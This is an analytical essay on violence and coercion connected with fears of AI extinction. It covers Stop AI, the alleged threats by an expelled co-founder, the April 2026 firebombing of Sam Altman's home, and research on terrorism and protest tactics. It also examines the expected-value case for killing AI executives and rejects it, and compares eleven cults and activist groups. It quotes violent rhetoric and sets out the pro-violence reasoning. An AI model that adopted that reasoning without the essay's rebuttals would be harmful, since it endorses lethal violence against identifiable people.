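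Stop AI is a splinter group because its founders had to leave a larger organization but kept that organization's central belief. It is also a radical flank because it demands more than PauseAI does and uses tactics that PauseAI rejects. However, its blockades were very different from attacks. The activists broke the law in public and waited for the police, as supporters of Just Stop Oil did.

### Sam Kirchner's disappearance

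In November 2025, Kirchner, then 27, allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, another Stop AI leader, in a dispute over access to the group's money. He reportedly suggested during the dispute that Stop AI should abandon nonviolence. The others expelled him, and a few days later he disappeared. They feared he might attack people at OpenAI, so they contacted the company and the police.

On November 21, callers told the police that Kirchner was threatening to go to several OpenAI offices in San Francisco to "murder people". OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place, and its security team circulated pictures of him and advised staff to take off their badges before leaving the building. No attack took place. Kirchner was still missing in July 2026 and had not given his side. The most serious evidence of his intentions is what other people told the police.

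Stop AI's leaders reported their friend and former colleague on the basis of a suspicion, even though some of the group's members were facing trial and a police search for a founder was likely to make the whole group look dangerous. Aum's leaders had a similar worry when a follower died, and they hid the death. Reporting was easier for Stop AI's leaders than it would have been for Aum's, because one Stop AI leader was the victim of the alleged crime and none had taken part in it.

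Stop AI says it removed both of its founders in 2025. By April 2026, five people led the group, which was still protesting outside AI companies in San Francisco. One of the five, Valerie Sizemore, told Goldman that organizing nonviolent protests had become more important, "to give people something other than violence to do".

### The attack of April 10, 2026

The most detailed account of the attack on Altman's home is an FBI agent's sworn statement in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026). It alleges that at about 3:37 a.m. on April 10, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at two neighboring houses that Altman owns in San Francisco. The top of a driveway gate caught fire, and nobody was hurt.

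At about 5 a.m. Moreno-Gama allegedly reached OpenAI's headquarters, three miles away, and hit the glass doors with a chair. Security staff said he told them he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and reported finding incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a three-part document.

The first part, "Your Last Warning", had his name under the title. In it he wrote that he had "killed /attempted to kill" Altman, and that if he was going to call on others to kill, he "must lead by example". He listed names and addresses that appeared to belong to executives, board members and investors in AI companies. The second part, "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction", was about the danger of AI. The last was a letter telling Altman that if he survived, he should take it as a divine sign to redeem himself. According to Villalobos, Moreno-Gama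 emailed a similar version to people at his former college the same day.

If he wrote the document, it is much better evidence of his motive than anything he or his lawyers have said since, because he wrote it before he had a defense to prepare. It shows that he connected the killing with extinction, but not that fear of extinction was enough to make him do it. Kaczynski's essay also didn't fully explain his motives.

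Investigators later considered whether he had help. Police were trying to identify a young woman who phoned his San Francisco hotel on April 8 to request a late checkout for him, according to records obtained by the San Francisco Chronicle (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). He spent that night in Redding, in the far north of California, then returned to the same hotel. The authorities have not explained the trip. Two days after the attack, a housekeeper found a gun in a room registered to him. The phone call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, since a friend who knew nothing of his plans could have made it.

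### The charges and the defense

Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama on April 13 with attempting to destroy property with explosives and with possessing an unregistered firearm. The second charge refers to the alleged firebomb, because the registration law counts incendiary devices as firearms. The first charge carries between five and 20 years in prison, and the second up to ten. The chief federal prosecutor in San Francisco said in his office's announcement, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), that prosecutors would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama wanted to change public policy or coerce officials. Federal law defines domestic terrorism but has no separate crime of that name, so the label would mainly affect the investigation and the sentence.

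The state charges are more serious and together carry a sentence of 19 years to life. They include two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard, according to ABC News' *Man charged with attempted murder after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (2026). They also include attempted arson and attempted criminal threats.

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5. His public defender, Diamond Ward, has made two arguments, the first of which is that the prosecutors have exaggerated what happened. "This case is a property crime at best," she said after his first court appearance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). Attempted murder requires an intent to kill, and only a gate burned. As late as May, officials had not said whether Altman was at home. But the document and the words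 the guards reported are direct evidence of intent, if a jury accepts them, and an attempt need not come close to succeeding.

Her second argument is about his mental health. According to Newsday (2026), Ward calls him a kind, hard-working person who had publicly supported peaceful responses to the danger of AI. He was attending community college and working part-time at a pizzeria. His parents said he had never harmed anyone and had recently begun to have mental health problems. At a hearing on July 8, the court heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which lets some defendants get treatment instead of being prosecuted. Ward said he had been in acute psychosis at the time and was now getting treatment, but that the defense was not asking for diversion for now. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19, when prosecutors must show that they have enough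 evidence for a trial, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

The hotel bookings and the list of addresses suggest at least several days of planning. He could still have been psychotic, since people with delusions can plan carefully. If he was, his beliefs about AI would still be relevant, because delusions often take their content from what a person already reads and fears, but he would be a poor example of where those beliefs lead in people who are well.

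### Moreno-Gama's contact with the two groups

Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's public server on Discord, a chat service, about two years before the attack. PauseAI says he posted 34 messages there, none of which explicitly called for violence. On December 3, 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Someone urging people to attend a demonstration could have written the same sentence, though it looks sinister after the attack. Elmore told Goldman that Moreno-Gama had no role in PauseAI and that her American organization does its planning outside the Discord server.

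His contact with Stop AI was briefer. According to the group, he joined its public forum several months before the attack, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone answered with a firm yes, and he stopped posting. The rule kept talk of violence off the forum, but it also meant nobody there heard what he wanted to say. Both groups had an interest in showing they barely knew him, but they gave exact figures and quotations that investigators with access to the accounts could check. Their statements also fit his lawyer's description of a man who had until recently favored peaceful measures.

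He had never belonged to an organization he could split from, so he was not part of a splinter group. The evidence so far indicates that he acted alone. Even if the woman who called the hotel turns out to have helped him, two people would not be a faction of a movement. The most similar cases are Kaczynski and Maximilian Snyder, who both seem to have known a movement mainly through its writings.

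Kirchner is closer to the idea of a splinter, since he helped found Stop AI, a splinter group that has kept to nonviolence. But Stop AI had expelled him by the time of the alleged threats, and nobody appears to have followed him out. In both cases the danger came from a single person at the edge of a group or outside it.

This difference affected who could raise the alarm. Kirchner's colleagues saw him every few days and noticed that he had changed. People on PauseAI's server knew Moreno-Gama as an occasional name in a chat channel. His parents had noticed that he was unwell, but they were in Texas.

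### Other attacks and their motives

Fear of extinction is only one of the reasons people have attacked targets connected with AI. Early on April 6, 2026, four days before the attack in San Francisco, someone fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, a city councilman in Indianapolis. Gibson had supported a data center project in his district, and a note under his doormat read "No Data Centers". *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) begins its timeline of recent attacks in Europe and North America with a fire that an insurrectionary anarchist cell set at a construction site in November 2025.

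| Incident | Apparent motive | Link to a group |
|---|---|---|
| Arson at a construction site, November 2025 | Opposition to technology in general | Carried out by an anarchist cell |
| Alleged threats against OpenAI's staff, November 2025 | Fear of extinction | Stop AI had expelled the suspect, a co-founder |
| Shots at Ron Gibson's home, April 6, 2026 | Opposition to a local data center | Unclear |
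| Attack on Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters, April 10, 2026 | Fear of extinction | The suspect had posted in both groups' public forums but belonged to neither |

None of the four was plainly about jobs, although many people worry about losing work to AI. The motives also overlap less than one might expect from the dates. Someone may object to a data center because of electricity bills, water or noise, and would have no complaint if the company built it in another state. Moving it would not address the fears of someone who expects the AI inside it to kill everyone. The pause that PauseAI demands would not satisfy an anarchist who wants to end industrial technology.

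Local disputes may be the larger source of threats. *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026), published in May by the Soufan Center, a research organization that studies political violence, found that some of the most threatening language online was about local decisions on new data centers. It also reported that in the previous month the most extreme rhetoric had turned into the targeting of individuals. By July, the center had been collecting such material for a year. Its *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) concluded that explicit and credible threats were still a small part of what opponents of data centers wrote, though this could change.

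These incidents are also a small part of American political violence. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) counted 39 attacks and 35 disrupted plots in 2025 with links to extremist movements, online radicalization or personal grievances, a total 27% higher than the year before. The attacks killed 50 people. People drawn to violence in 2026 had many causes to choose from, and some who named AI might have attacked for another cause a few years earlier. Nobody can test this for an individual, but it is a reason not to attribute each attack entirely to the cause the attacker named.

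### Explanations from terrorism research

Terrorism researchers have mostly asked how attackers might use AI, for example to write propaganda or plan a bombing. Since the April attacks, more of them have asked whether AI could become a target. *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe 2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares the record of anti-AI violence with how earlier terrorist causes emerged.

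In the earlier cases, a cause lasted when people could join it. Any cell, for example, could join the Earth Liberation Front by following its guidelines. Moreno-Gama's document reads like an attempt to start something similar, because in it he asked others to join him and listed targets. But the Front drew its arsonists from circles of friends, which an email to a college cannot replace.

Lubrano sees more of a pattern. He argues that the attacks of late 2025 and early 2026 show a fragmented but converging anti-technology extremism consolidating as a cause of terrorism. The attacks did come close together, and some had similar targets, but the differences in motive suggest that the attackers may have had little else in common. Lubrano also told Goldman that people who want to destroy technology by force are clearly distinct from those who want to regulate or pause it.

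Another explanation is that AI spreads responsibility for harm. When a company replaces workers with software, or a government program denies a benefits claim, the harm may follow from choices that many people made months earlier without knowing who would suffer, so the victims cannot find anyone who decided to hurt them. Studies of political violence have long found that angry people are more likely to act when they have someone specific to blame. If AI makes it hard to identify the people responsible, according to this theory, some of the anger will turn on whoever is visible, such as a famous executive, a researcher or a councilman who voted for a building permit. The anger could also come from inside the industry, from workers displaced by automation or from AI researchers who have come to feel that their own work is wrong.

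The theory is plausible for lost jobs and denied benefits, but it explains the two attacks of April 2026 less well. Gibson had publicly supported a data center in his own district, and Altman runs the company whose work Moreno-Gama feared, so neither was a substitute for someone who could not be found. Extinction is also a harm that has not happened yet, so the difficulty of tracing past decisions has little to do with the fear of it. On this kind of fear, the theory claims that people become more dangerous when they believe that ordinary politics cannot prevent the disaster. No one has tested the theory on a large set of cases, and its proponents offer it as a way to recognize new threats rather than to predict how many there will be.

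The same researchers expect attackers to change targets as companies improve their security. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* cites an April 2026 analysis in CTC Sentinel, a journal published at West Point, warning that attackers who cannot reach a well-guarded data center may turn to less protected parts of the network that serves it. This could endanger people with no connection to AI, including contractors and anyone who depends on the same power supply.

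### Official warnings and lawful protest

American police and intelligence agencies have begun to warn each other about "anti-technology extremists". *WIRED* revealed the warnings. *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows* connects them with attacks on chief executives, nationwide protests against data centers and worry about jobs, though only the attacks are crimes. The New American's *Feds Targeting “Anti-Tech Extremism” as AI Backlash Spreads* objects that the label can also cover privacy advocates, environmentalists and people who simply do not want AI. The New American is strongly partisan and distrusts federal agencies in general, but this objection does not depend on its politics. The FBI's treatment of Earth First! in 1989 and 1990 shows that the concern is reasonable.

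A category as broad as "anti-tech" is also a poor tool for finding attackers, because attackers are so rare. Suppose that 100,000 people post hostile comments about AI and ten of them are planning violence. A very good screening method might catch nine of the ten and wrongly flag only 1% of the others. That 1% is about 1,000 people, so more than 99% of those flagged would be harmless. The real numbers are unknown, but attacks are rare enough that any plausible figures would give a similar result.

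The Counter Extremism Project recommends looking for a specific target, reconnaissance, the ability to carry out an attack and steps toward one, rather than opposition to AI alone. This standard would have separated the two cases sensibly. Moreno-Gama's message about midnight named no target and showed no sign of preparation, so the police would have had no good reason to investigate him for it. His list of addresses would have met the standard, but it is unclear whether anyone else saw it before the day of the attack. In Kirchner's case, people who knew him gave the police a name and a likely target. The police did not need to surveil activists to get this information, but they did need activists who were willing to call them.

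Companies face the same problem on a smaller scale. OpenAI's security team circulated Kirchner's picture in response to a report about him, because staff needed to recognize him. A judge issued the order that kept Reichstadter off the company's property, so he could contest it. Routine monitoring of everyone who joins a protest would be neither tied to a report about a particular person nor open to challenge before a judge, and it would mostly affect peaceful protesters.

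Events around 1970 give some support to Lubrano's warning against treating peaceful critics as a security threat, though the environmental saboteurs of the 1990s are a counterexample. Activists also have a reason to keep acting openly if they can win something by lawful means. By July 2026, New York had become the first state to impose a statewide moratorium on the largest data centers, which its government presented as a way to protect the environment and hold down electricity bills.

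## Does a risk of extinction justify violence?

If Daniel Moreno-Gama wrote the document that police reported finding on him, he believed that the danger of extinction justified killing people who run AI companies. Critics of the AI safety communities had feared for years that someone would draw this conclusion. Nearly everyone in those communities rejects it, but for different reasons, some better than others.

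### The expected-value argument

The case for violence relies on expected value, the average of an action's possible results, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose an attack would cut the chance of human extinction by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. About 8 billion people are alive, so the cut would save 80,000 lives on average. The death of one executive, or of everyone in an office building, looks small next to that number, and smaller still to people who also count the future generations that extinction would prevent.

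This calculation does not include the total risk of extinction. A person who puts that risk at 5% and one who puts it at 90% get the same answer if both think an attack would lower it by the same small amount.

The weak point in this argument is the belief that the attack would lower the risk of extinction. If the attack has a 40% chance of lowering the risk by one in 100,000 and a 60% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected gain is 32,000 lives and the expected loss is 48,000. That is a net loss of 16,000 lives on average, not counting the victims. Counting them barely changes the result, since an attack that killed 100 people would break even if its chance of lowering the risk were 50.06%. Whether the attack saves lives on average therefore depends on whether that chance is above or below about 50%, and nobody can measure an effect of one in 100,000 on an event that has never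 happened.

Someone who thinks that slowing AI makes extinction more likely, perhaps because AI could stop a terrible pandemic, could use the same calculation to justify murdering safety researchers.

There are reasons to expect an attack to do more harm than good. It can make everyone who asks for regulation look dangerous, and it gives companies an excuse to be more secretive. It also ends the attacker's chance of doing anything useful by lawful means.

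### Whether one executive or company matters

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for years that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, answered the case for violence in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay he published after the attack on Altman's home. He thinks that only a worldwide ban could work, because a superintelligence built in Iceland would be as deadly as one built in California. He argues that if Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, which he runs, its owners would replace him, and that if a government ruined one AI company, others would buy the chips. If a researcher died before making a discovery, somebody else would make a different one a few months later. In his view, stopping 5% of AI research would only delay everyone's death a little, rather than save 5% of humanity. He compares an attacker to a parent who starts killing puppies because a child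 has cancer, and writes that "killing puppies doesn't cure cancer", however desperate the parent is.

One LessWrong reader objected that puppies have nothing to do with cancer, whereas an AI executive does have some influence over AI. The objection is fair, because people are not fully replaceable and a few months' delay could matter if others used the time well. But events at OpenAI suggest that they are largely replaceable. When its board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to him and to the staff who threatened to follow him, so mostly the same people would have continued similar work at another company.

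An argument that violence would fail also doesn't establish what its author would say if violence worked. When people on social media asked whether terrorism would be worth it if it were practical, Yudkowsky replied that he had not said so. Another commenter on the essay was dissatisfied with the whole exchange and observed that long explanations of why terrorism would not work make some readers uneasy.

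### Moral limits on killing

Many moral traditions hold that killing an innocent person is wrong even when it would produce a better result. In a standard example, a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing a healthy visitor for organs. Almost everyone thinks the surgeon must not do it, even though more people would live. In these traditions, a person's right not to be murdered is not weighed against the number of lives the murder would save.

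Both law and most ethical accounts allow force in defense of others only when the threat is imminent and the force is necessary and likely to stop it. An attacker might claim this defense for killing AI executives, arguing that they are not innocent because they are endangering everyone. But killing an executive whose deputy will take over the next day does not stop the threat, and people who can still vote, sue, lobby and protest have other means. Arson would also endanger guards, neighbors and children, who threaten nobody.

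Some philosophers, known as threshold deontologists, think the ban on killing no longer applies when enough lives are at stake. Preventing human extinction would be an obvious candidate for an exception, so their view cannot rule out every killing. But their usual examples are cases in which the killing would almost certainly prevent the disaster. An act that might raise or lower the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, without anyone knowing which, is far from that level of certainty.

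### Rules against trusting one's own reasoning

Yudkowsky judges actions by their results, but in 2008 he reached a similar prohibition through different reasoning. *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* suggests that humans may have evolved to believe sincerely that they should seize power for the good of the group, and then to use it for themselves. He calls this running on "corrupted hardware". If he is right, the feeling that a terrible act would serve the common good is poor evidence that it would, and people who know this about themselves should adopt the flat rule "do not murder even for the good of the tribe". He deliberately left out the word "seems", because people told not to kill when it merely seems beneficial will answer that in their case it really is.

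Yudkowsky called such rules ethical injunctions. His further reason for them was that some kinds of action look fine in the planner's calculations but occasionally go disastrously wrong for reasons the calculations left out. Redoing the calculations with both dangers included would not solve the problem, he argued, because the same unreliable mind would be doing them. He had also noticed that people who thought they had outgrown ordinary ethics always decided that they were allowed to do more.

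He doubted that such rules could be absolute. He would not condemn the Norwegian saboteurs who sank a ferry during the Second World War to keep heavy water from Germany's nuclear program, although 18 people died. But the saboteurs were fighting for their country against an occupying army.

The earlier cases support Yudkowsky's distrust. Mori's followers beat their comrades to make them better revolutionaries, and Asahara's disciples believed they were sending their victims to a better rebirth. Many of them seem to have been sincere. But a published rule restrains only people who accept it. The Zizians, who took Yudkowsky's decision theory very seriously, could have read his 2008 essay in the Sequences.

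### The unilateralist's curse

Even people who reason carefully and without selfish motives face another problem, which *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes with a simple model. Several people who all want the common good could each take a step that would affect everyone, and each decides alone. If the step is harmful and their estimates of its value contain random errors, the person who most overestimates its value decides for all of them.

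If each of *N* people has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a violent act to be good, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For ten people, each with a 5% chance of error, this is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. For a hundred people, it is more than 99%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent. Members of a close group tend to make the same mistake, which makes it less likely that any of them will act, but also less likely that the others will object if one does.

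The problem resembles one in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the prize's value the most. A sensible bidder allows for this and bids less. Similarly, a person who finds that nobody else would take some drastic step should treat that as evidence that they are mistaken. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" for such situations. People can follow it by sharing their evidence, demanding a much larger expected benefit before acting alone, or deferring to the law or to what a majority would decide. They can do this without changing their minds, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Someone thinking of attacking an AI company can easily find out the majority's view, because thousands of people share the fear of extinction and almost all of them have decided against violence.

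The main objection is that people who ignored the majority have done a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with the same access would presumably have voted against it. They suggest that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have wanted the leak. They also concede that the historical record does not clearly favor conformity, a concession that *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, emphasizes. The objection is strong for leaks and inventions but much weaker for murder. Ellsberg gave the public information and let people decide what to do, while a killer makes an irreversible decision for everyone else.

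### Whether radical tactics help a cause

Someone might still hope that violence would help politically by forcing the public to pay attention. Most of the relevant research is about disruption and property damage, and much less is about attacks on people.

Disruptive protest can reduce public support for a movement. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which participants learned about protesters who did things like blocking highways or vandalizing property. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site. Support for the movement fell in all six, and support for its central cause fell in five. Even conservatives thought less of anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic. Activists do not seem to expect this. The researchers also surveyed 121 activists, and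 all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. They believed that such tactics would win people over.

Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that the experiments show every participant a protest, whereas in real life far more people hear about a disruptive protest than about a quiet one. A tactic that persuades a smaller share of the people who see it could still do more for a cause. Some evidence supports this. A later study, described in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), found that extreme climate protests reduced support for the group behind them but increased concern about climate change. In Britain, Insulate Britain blocked major roads and was very unpopular. Social Change Lab, which studies protest, nevertheless credits it with making home insulation a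 prominent issue, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. More moderate groups then won changes in policy.

A radical flank can also make moderates look reasonable. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 participants. Each participant read about one group, whose tactics and demands varied between participants, and then about a moderate group, which was described the same way to everyone. In the climate experiment, the radical version of the first group damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Average support for the moderate group was 73.2 out of 100 among participants who read about these tactics, compared with 69.3 among those who read about peaceful marches. Radical demands alone had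 no such effect.

The moderates' gain was small, and the radicals lost support. In a similar experiment on animal rights, radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by 0.24 points but cut support for the group that used them by 0.95 points on the same scale. The researchers also warn that their design favors this result. Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, so the contrast was fresh, and no opponent tried to persuade them that the groups were the same. After the attack on Altman's home, critics did try to link PauseAI to the suspect.

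Neither experiment described a killing, so neither is evidence that murder would make PauseAI more popular. The best historical evidence on violence comes from Omar Wasow, a political scientist who studied Black-led protests in the United States from 1960 to 1972. According to PoliSciData, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5% in counties near nonviolent protests. Violent protests in 1968 likely shifted white voters 1.5 to 7.9% toward the Republicans, which may have decided the election. Wasow used rainfall to test whether the violence caused the shift, since rain discourages riots but should not otherwise change how people vote months later.

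He explained the mechanism to Science News, in *What the 1960s civil rights protests can teach us about fighting racism*. A nonviolent protest tended to produce a front-page headline about civil rights the next day, while a violent one tended to produce a headline with a word like "riot", and the public began to worry about crime. The 1960s riots were far larger than anything connected with AI. Enos, a scholar whom Blei interviewed about the study, also cautioned that racial politics has changed a great deal since then.

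Research on whole campaigns supports the same conclusion. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Some of the difference may come from circumstances, since people are more likely to take up arms against a government that shoots protesters. The campaigns also had mass movements behind them, which a lone attacker lacks.

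The evidence that violence fails to help a cause is stronger than the evidence that it backfires. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* cited a 2021 analysis by Orazani and colleagues that pooled experiments in which people read news articles about protests. Nonviolent protest modestly raised support for a cause, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Violent protest lowered it by 0.04 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero. After reviewing this and other research, the commenter was 80% confident that violent protests don't work but only 40% confident that they backfire. Another reader replied that researchers would be reluctant to publish a finding that violence works. That may be true, but the possibility of unpublished studies is no reason to think an attack would succeed.

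### The dispute over talk of doom

Some critics think that AI safety communities lead people toward violence even when the communities don't endorse it. Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who knew Sam Kirchner, told The Atlantic that people who expect the apocalypse can commit to nonviolence. But Torres added that the mindset "does incline people toward thinking, Well, maybe any measure might be justifiable", as Futurism's *Anti-AI Activist on the Run as Police Warn That He’s Armed* reported.

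Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and longtime critic of these communities, collected statements by Stop AI's founders in the Techdirt article *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. In September 2024, Guido Reichstadter wrote that if people treated AI developers with caution proportional to the danger, many of them "would have a bullet put through their head". A month later, Kirchner said on a podcast that he did not care about his criminal record, since everyone might soon be dead.

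Reichstadter's statement is more serious than Kirchner's. Kirchner was explaining why he was willing to be arrested for blocking a door, and many peaceful activists talk this way. Reichstadter did not call for a killing, but he described killing as a proportionate response, which is very close to the expected-value argument.

Weiss-Blatt's criticism extends beyond these two men. After the attack on Altman's home, she told Goldman that anxious young followers "can be radicalized by apocalyptic AI rhetoric, even without explicit calls for violence". She accepted that Holly Elmore of PauseAI US never advocates violence, but accused her of raising the stakes. Elmore called attempts to connect her group with the attack a smear. She said PauseAI's ban on violence had always been clear, and that the group vets volunteers and tightly controls its messages to keep extreme views out. When the attack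 happened, Elmore was on her way to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress.

Yudkowsky agrees that leaders have a duty to ask their followers to behave, and says they do. But he thinks they cannot succeed every time, given how common mental illness is, and that society should not let the most unstable listener decide what everyone else may discuss. He also mocks the argument that AI cannot be dangerous because someone might use the danger to justify violence. That argument would be bad reasoning, but rejecting it does not answer Torres, whose point was about how the belief affects people, not whether it is true.

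Critics often reply that Yudkowsky has called for violence himself. In a 2023 article for Time he wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He meant that countries should agree on a ban, announce in advance how they would enforce it, and attack only if diplomacy failed. Unlike a firebombing, such an attack comes with a warning, and anyone can avoid it by obeying the ban. He also retracted and apologized for an interview remark that imagined the United States and China enforcing such a treaty with nuclear weapons.

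One LessWrong reader objected that states can be as unpredictable as criminals, and that Parliament was justified in using force against King Charles I. This is a reasonable point about tyranny, but the United States has courts and elections, and Congress is considering bills on AI. A stronger criticism of the airstrike proposal is that it could start a war with a nuclear power, a risk Yudkowsky has considered and would accept. Even if this is reckless, he is asking for a treaty, not private attacks.

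Futurism points out that Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, can sound much like the activists when they talk about catastrophe. Altman responded to the attack by asking people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But if predicting extinction makes a speaker responsible for what listeners do, Altman shares responsibility for the attack on his own home.

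Nobody has measured how much warnings of extinction contribute to violence. Very many people have heard them and almost none have attacked anyone, so the effect on a typical listener must be tiny. But if warnings reached 50 million people and moved one in ten million to violence, there would still be five attackers. Warnings about climate change or nuclear war carry the same risk, and staying silent is also harmful if the danger is real.

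Most of Weiss-Blatt's worst examples, however, go beyond predicting a disaster. Stop AI accused OpenAI of the "attempted murder of everyone", and Reichstadter said the company's people "want to see you dead". The public needs to hear the evidence that AI could kill everyone in order to judge it. Calling particular people murderers adds nothing to that evidence, and it gives an angry listener someone to attack.

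## What predicts coercion and violence

Most people who expect a catastrophe never attack anyone, so fear of one alone cannot explain why a few groups turned violent. Researchers have looked for explanations in how groups work internally, the outside pressure they face and the people who join them, with modest success.

### Eleven groups compared

Lone actors such as Kaczynski had no leader, shared home or split to compare, so the table covers only groups.

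| Group | Source of the split | Outside ties | Leadership | Living arrangements | Secrecy | Earlier harm to members | Conflict with authorities | Rule against killing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidians under Florence Houteff | Adventist church expelled the founder | Mailings to Adventists | One prophet | Shared property | Low | None known | None known | None known | Failed date and breakup; no violence |
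| Branch Davidians under Koresh | Rival claims to be the next prophet | Some outside jobs | One prophet | Shared property | Partial | Sexual abuse of girls | Raid and siege | None; armed for a final battle | More than 80 dead, four of them agents |
| Weather Underground | Faction fight over strategy and ideology | Sympathizers gave money and shelter | Small committee | Collectives, then cells | High from 1970 | Harsh criticism sessions | Arrests, federal charges | From spring 1970 | Three members dead; later bombings killed nobody |
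| United Red Army | Splits in the student left, then a merger | Almost none | Two leaders | Mountain cabins | Nearly total | Killing of two deserters, then beatings | Manhunt | None | Twelve members and three outsiders dead |
| Earth Liberation Front | Left Earth First! over its nonviolence | Friends and sympathizers | None | No common base | High | None known | FBI investigation | Yes | Arson; no known deaths |
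| Aum Shinrikyo | None | Renunciates cut off their families | One guru | Communes | High, even inside | Beatings, a death in training | Lawsuits; police acted late | At first, then abandoned | More than 25 murders |
| Leverage Research | None | Faded for many | Founder, with trainers below him | Shared building for about half | High, even inside | Exhausting sessions, fear of "demons" | None known | Not an issue | Psychological harm; no attacks |
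| Black Lotus | None | Leader taught distrust of outsiders | One leader | Festival camp | Leader controlled who heard what | Alleged sexual violations | None known | Not an issue | Psychological harm; no attacks |
| Zizians | Quarrel with CFAR and MIRI | Several cut off their friends | Disputed | Boats, then box trucks | High | Sleep loss, one suicide | Arrests, eviction suit, flight | None known | Six violent deaths; no convictions |
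| Just Stop Oil | Left Extinction Rebellion over tactics | Open to the public | Several founders | No common base | Low | None known | Arrests at protests | Yes | Disruption; no killings |
| Stop AI | PauseAI expelled its founders over lawbreaking | Open to the public | Several leaders | No common base | Low | One alleged assault | Arrests at protests | Yes | Blockades; expelled co-founder allegedly made threats |

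Apocalyptic belief does not distinguish the violent groups from the others. Florence Houteff's followers hurt nobody, though they were more certain of the end than almost anyone else in the table, since they had a date and sold their possessions to prepare for it. Just Stop Oil's founders also expected a catastrophe. Black Lotus seems to have had no such belief, yet it seriously harmed its members.

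Several other supposed danger signs fail in the same way. Houteff's followers lived together under one prophet near Waco, as Koresh's did. The Earth Liberation Front was highly secretive, and the FBI pursued it for years. Stop AI and Just Stop Oil were often in trouble with the police.

The teaching that violence is a duty, or even a kindness, appears only in groups whose members killed people, allegedly killed people or planned to. Mori's followers beat their friends to improve them, and Asahara's believed that murder could save a soul. Koresh prepared his followers to fight in a final battle. LaSota's circle thought they had to resist any threat absolutely. Weatherman believed that only armed action counted as revolutionary when one of its cells was planning to bomb a dance.

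This pattern is partly a product of hindsight, because people seldom search a group's writings for such ideas except after a killing. Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI described shooting AI developers as a proportionate response to the danger, but nobody in his group shot anyone.

By contrast, no group in the table is known to have killed anyone while it had a rule against killing and took it seriously. The rule may be only part of the reason, since groups that adopt one are probably less inclined to kill in the first place. Aum also began with such a rule, but its members let Asahara decide what it meant, and he reinterpreted it to justify killing. Nobody in the Earth Liberation Front had the authority to reinterpret its rule for everyone else.

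### Predictors of coercion

The predictors of coercion differ somewhat from those of violence. Conflict with the authorities, for instance, has little to do with coercion. Neither Leverage nor Black Lotus is known to have been in trouble with the police when its members suffered most.

In most of the coercive groups, members depended on the group for several things at once and had few outsiders to ask for a second opinion. They also faced accusations that nobody could disprove, such as holding bourgeois attitudes (in the Japanese mountains) or carrying contagious demons (in Oakland). A dominant leader made things much worse at Black Lotus, but at Leverage a lot of the harm came from colleagues of similar rank.

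Shared housing is not enough to produce coercion. Residents of Benton House also lived together and felt that the future depended on them, but they were learning skills and finding jobs, so leaving became easier over time, whereas at Leverage it became harder. Brennan reports that Leverage disliked firing people and moved those who fitted in badly between research groups. This was presumably meant kindly, but it kept people whom the methods were hurting and some who were hurting others.

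Beliefs probably matter more for coercion than for violence, because they affect how much mistreatment members will accept. Many rationalists who expect extinction lack the skills to work on AI safety, and Brennan says they attach themselves to any project that might help. If the project goes bad, leaving can feel like abandoning humanity. One of Brennan's interviewees, who knew the Zizians, thought such high stakes also destroy a person's sense of proportion, so that a gunfight with the police feels about as serious as an argument over "who washed the dishes".

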